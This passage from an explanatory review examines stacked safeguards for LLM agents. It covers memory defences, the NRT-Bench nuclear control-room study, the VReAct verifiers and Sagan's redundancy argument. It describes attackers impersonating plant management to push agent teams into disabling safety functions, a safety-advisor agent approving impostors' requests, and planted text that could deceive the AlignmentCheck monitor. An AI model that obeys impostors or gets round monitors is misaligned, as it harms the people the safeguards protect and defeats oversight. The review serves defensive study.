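| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

Only token use added up across the stacked defences. No defence measurably reduced accuracy, alone or in the stack. The apparent gain of 4.7 points is probably not a benefit, because blocking a single turn changes which memories the agent extracts afterwards. Rebuilding the memory can shift the results considerably even when nothing is blocked. One conversation's score moved by 9 points under provenance checking, which blocked no turns.

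The reranker did more damage than its accuracy figure reflects. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. An annotator who didn't know how the agent had answered reviewed 50 of these decisions, and Bhowmik settled the unsure cases. They found only 2 that the memory's content justified. Another 26 had removed something relevant to the question, though only 3 of those turned a right answer into a wrong one. The reranker had access to neither the question nor the turn that the memory came from. A filter like this at the pumping station might discard "breaker 7 has tripped" as an odd, unsupported fragment, and the agent wouldn't notice until it needed that fact.

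The experiment is too weak a test to show that stacked defences do little harm. Two of the four never blocked anything, and one of those couldn't have, because the conversations don't record where their content came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. The defences also raised too few false alarms for the effects to add up to much. Bhowmik also warns that the experiment could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. For contrast, he cites a detector in AgentDojo whose false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

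An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered the agent's score by 4.4 points. About two thirds of that drop occurred because the agent with the reranker also used a different language model to answer questions. Measuring how a check affects performance requires keeping the agent's own model the same with and without the check.

### The same guardrails around two models

The checks described so far slow an agent down or hide things from it, but none of them makes attacks succeed more often. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a case in *NRT-Bench* where attacks did succeed more often with the checks in place. They simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant with a team of agents all running on the same language model. An attacker sends the team messages, for example while posing as the plant's management, and wins if the plant loses one of six critical safety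 functions, such as removing heat from the core.

Ten optional guardrails stand between the attacker, the agents and the plant. They include a check of signatures on incoming messages, a rule that two agents must agree to high-impact actions, and a requirement to cite a procedure. A further agent, the safety advisor, can comment on decisions but not veto them. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with about 72 attack sessions behind each figure:

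| Plant and team | GPT-5.4-mini, no guardrails | GPT-5.4-mini, all ten | Claude Haiku 4.5, no guardrails | Claude Haiku 4.5, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, with advisor | 18.1 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 43.1 |
| Normal operation, no advisor | 26.4 | 20.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Coolant leak, with advisor | 40.3 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Coolant leak, no advisor | 23.6 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 44.4 |

For GPT-5.4-mini, the guardrails cut successful attacks by 16.7 percentage points in normal operation and by 11.1 during the leak, both with the advisor present. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same guardrails raised the figure by 9.8 points in normal operation with the advisor. (The paper's text assigns the cut of 11.1 points to the runs without the advisor, where its table shows a rise of 5.6.)

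Lee and colleagues suggest that how well the guardrails work depends on the form in which the agents write. A guardrail can act on a formal request for action, a citation of a procedure or an escalation. The researchers think Claude Haiku more often expressed harmful steps in ordinary prose, which the guardrails' classifier couldn't recognise. This would explain why the guardrails protected Claude Haiku less than the other model, but not why they would make an attack more likely to succeed than having no guardrails.

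The rise of 9.8 points may be due to chance. It amounts to 31 successful attacks instead of 24, and a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 25. The cut of 11.1 points is equally uncertain. Of the three changes, only the cut of 16.7 points, from 13 successful attacks to 1, is clearly more than chance. The attacker also wrote new messages for each model, so some of the difference between the models may come from chance differences in the attacks. Lee and colleagues used a single random seed and say that the largest effects need repeating.

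The researchers conclude that whether guardrails help or hurt depends on the model and not on the configuration. Their table doesn't support this, because the guardrails helped each model in some settings and seemed to hurt it in others. It does support the more modest conclusion that developers can't test guardrails with one model and assume they will protect another equally well.

The advisor is another layer with mixed results. With the guardrails on in normal operation, adding it cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised them on Claude Haiku from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the records, the Claude Haiku advisor approved many requests from impostors that the GPT advisor rejected. In the other three settings, though, Claude Haiku did better with the advisor than without it. Adding the advisor to a GPT-5.4-mini team without guardrails raised failures during the leak from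 23.6% to 40.3%, the largest increase in the table.

Even a well-tested set of safeguards may stop suiting its agent when the model changes. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering. One said that safeguards against an older model's weaknesses had turned into "shackles" once the model improved. Updates by the model's provider can have this effect even when the builders change nothing, so someone has to keep retesting the checks. A one-off benchmark doesn't account for this ongoing work.

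### A planning stage without its verifier

A designer can also add a stage that needs a check of its own. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose pairing every stage of an agent's work with a verifier, and they tested part of this design on questions that require four facts in sequence. All versions of the agent ran on the same small language model:

| Version of the agent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
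| No checks | 0 of 10 |
| Checks on steps and answers | 8 of 10 |
| The same, plus a planner and rules for the plan's form | 1 of 10 |

The planner divided each question into subtasks, and fixed rules checked that the plan was well formed, but nothing checked whether the subtasks' results fitted together. In one run, the agent had to find the son of an Italian navigator who had explored a certain coast. The second subtask returned the wrong navigator, and the third started from that answer. Each intermediate answer still passed its own check, because it was present, of the right type and found in a source. Planning also used up the agent's budget of twelve steps, since dividing them among four subtasks left three for each, barely enough to search, read and answer once.

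Afoud and Wu then added a language model to judge the plans. It rejected every plan because the plan couldn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do. This helped only because the planner had been harming the agent's performance. Once the agent gave up planning, it did as well as it had without a planner.

The experiment used only five questions, each run twice. (Afoud and Wu state that the second run repeated the first exactly for the versions with checks, which is hard to reconcile with an odd total of 1.) The results are evidence that an unchecked stage can do harm, which supports their argument for more verification, but they don't show that a further check does harm.

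### Sagan's argument about redundancy

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave a general account of how added protection can backfire. He asked whether more guards make nuclear facilities more secure, and described three ways they might not.

The first is a stronger form of common-mode failure, in which an added check can itself be the source of the danger, rather than just missing the same cases as the others. For example, a guard who works for the thieves knows the site and has access to it. If each guard has a 1% chance of being such an insider, the chance of at least one among five guards is 4.9%. This risk grows as designers add checks, while the risk from a shared cause such as a stuck meter stays the same. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful cases independently, but also has a 0.5% chance of disabling all the protection. The total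 risk is then 2.0% with two checks and 1.6% with three, but a fourth raises it back to 2.0%.

The second is diffused responsibility. Guards who know others are watching may watch less carefully, each assuming that someone else will raise the alarm. The third is greater risk-taking, where people who feel better protected do more dangerous things, which cancels some or all of the added safety.

The agent studies support the first mechanism only in part. Stacked checks do fail together, but whether an added check can disable the rest depends on its powers. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can try to deceive AlignmentCheck with planted text. If that works, AlignmentCheck fails to flag the attack, but PromptGuard can still block it. A check that can only veto therefore can't allow what another check has blocked. An added check resembles Sagan's insider when its approval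 counts as permission, when it holds its own passwords, or when its advice influences the agent, as the advisor's did in NRT-Bench.

A fixed rule applies the same test however many other rules there are, so diffused responsibility can't affect it. But a language model might behave differently if it knows that another will review its decision. GPT-5.4-mini failed more often when the advisor joined during the leak, as one would expect if the operators had relied on the advisor, but Lee and colleagues don't report whether the operators checked less. To find out, someone could give the same operators the same requests and vary only whether they are told about a reviewer.

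None of the experiments could show whether safeguards lead people to take more risks, because the researchers fixed the agents' tasks in advance. Outside these experiments, Anthropic stopped asking users to approve most risky commands once it had a judge to screen them. In Anthropic's own test, the judge stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so the change probably made users safer. Lyu and colleagues found that teams sometimes leave out safeguards they know they need because the safeguards would slow the agent down.

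At the pumping station, the operator might respond to a new check by letting the agent switch pumps at night with no technician on site. The check's miss rate would not change, but a miss would do more damage. Measuring this effect would require comparing what operators allow their agents to do before and after installing a check.
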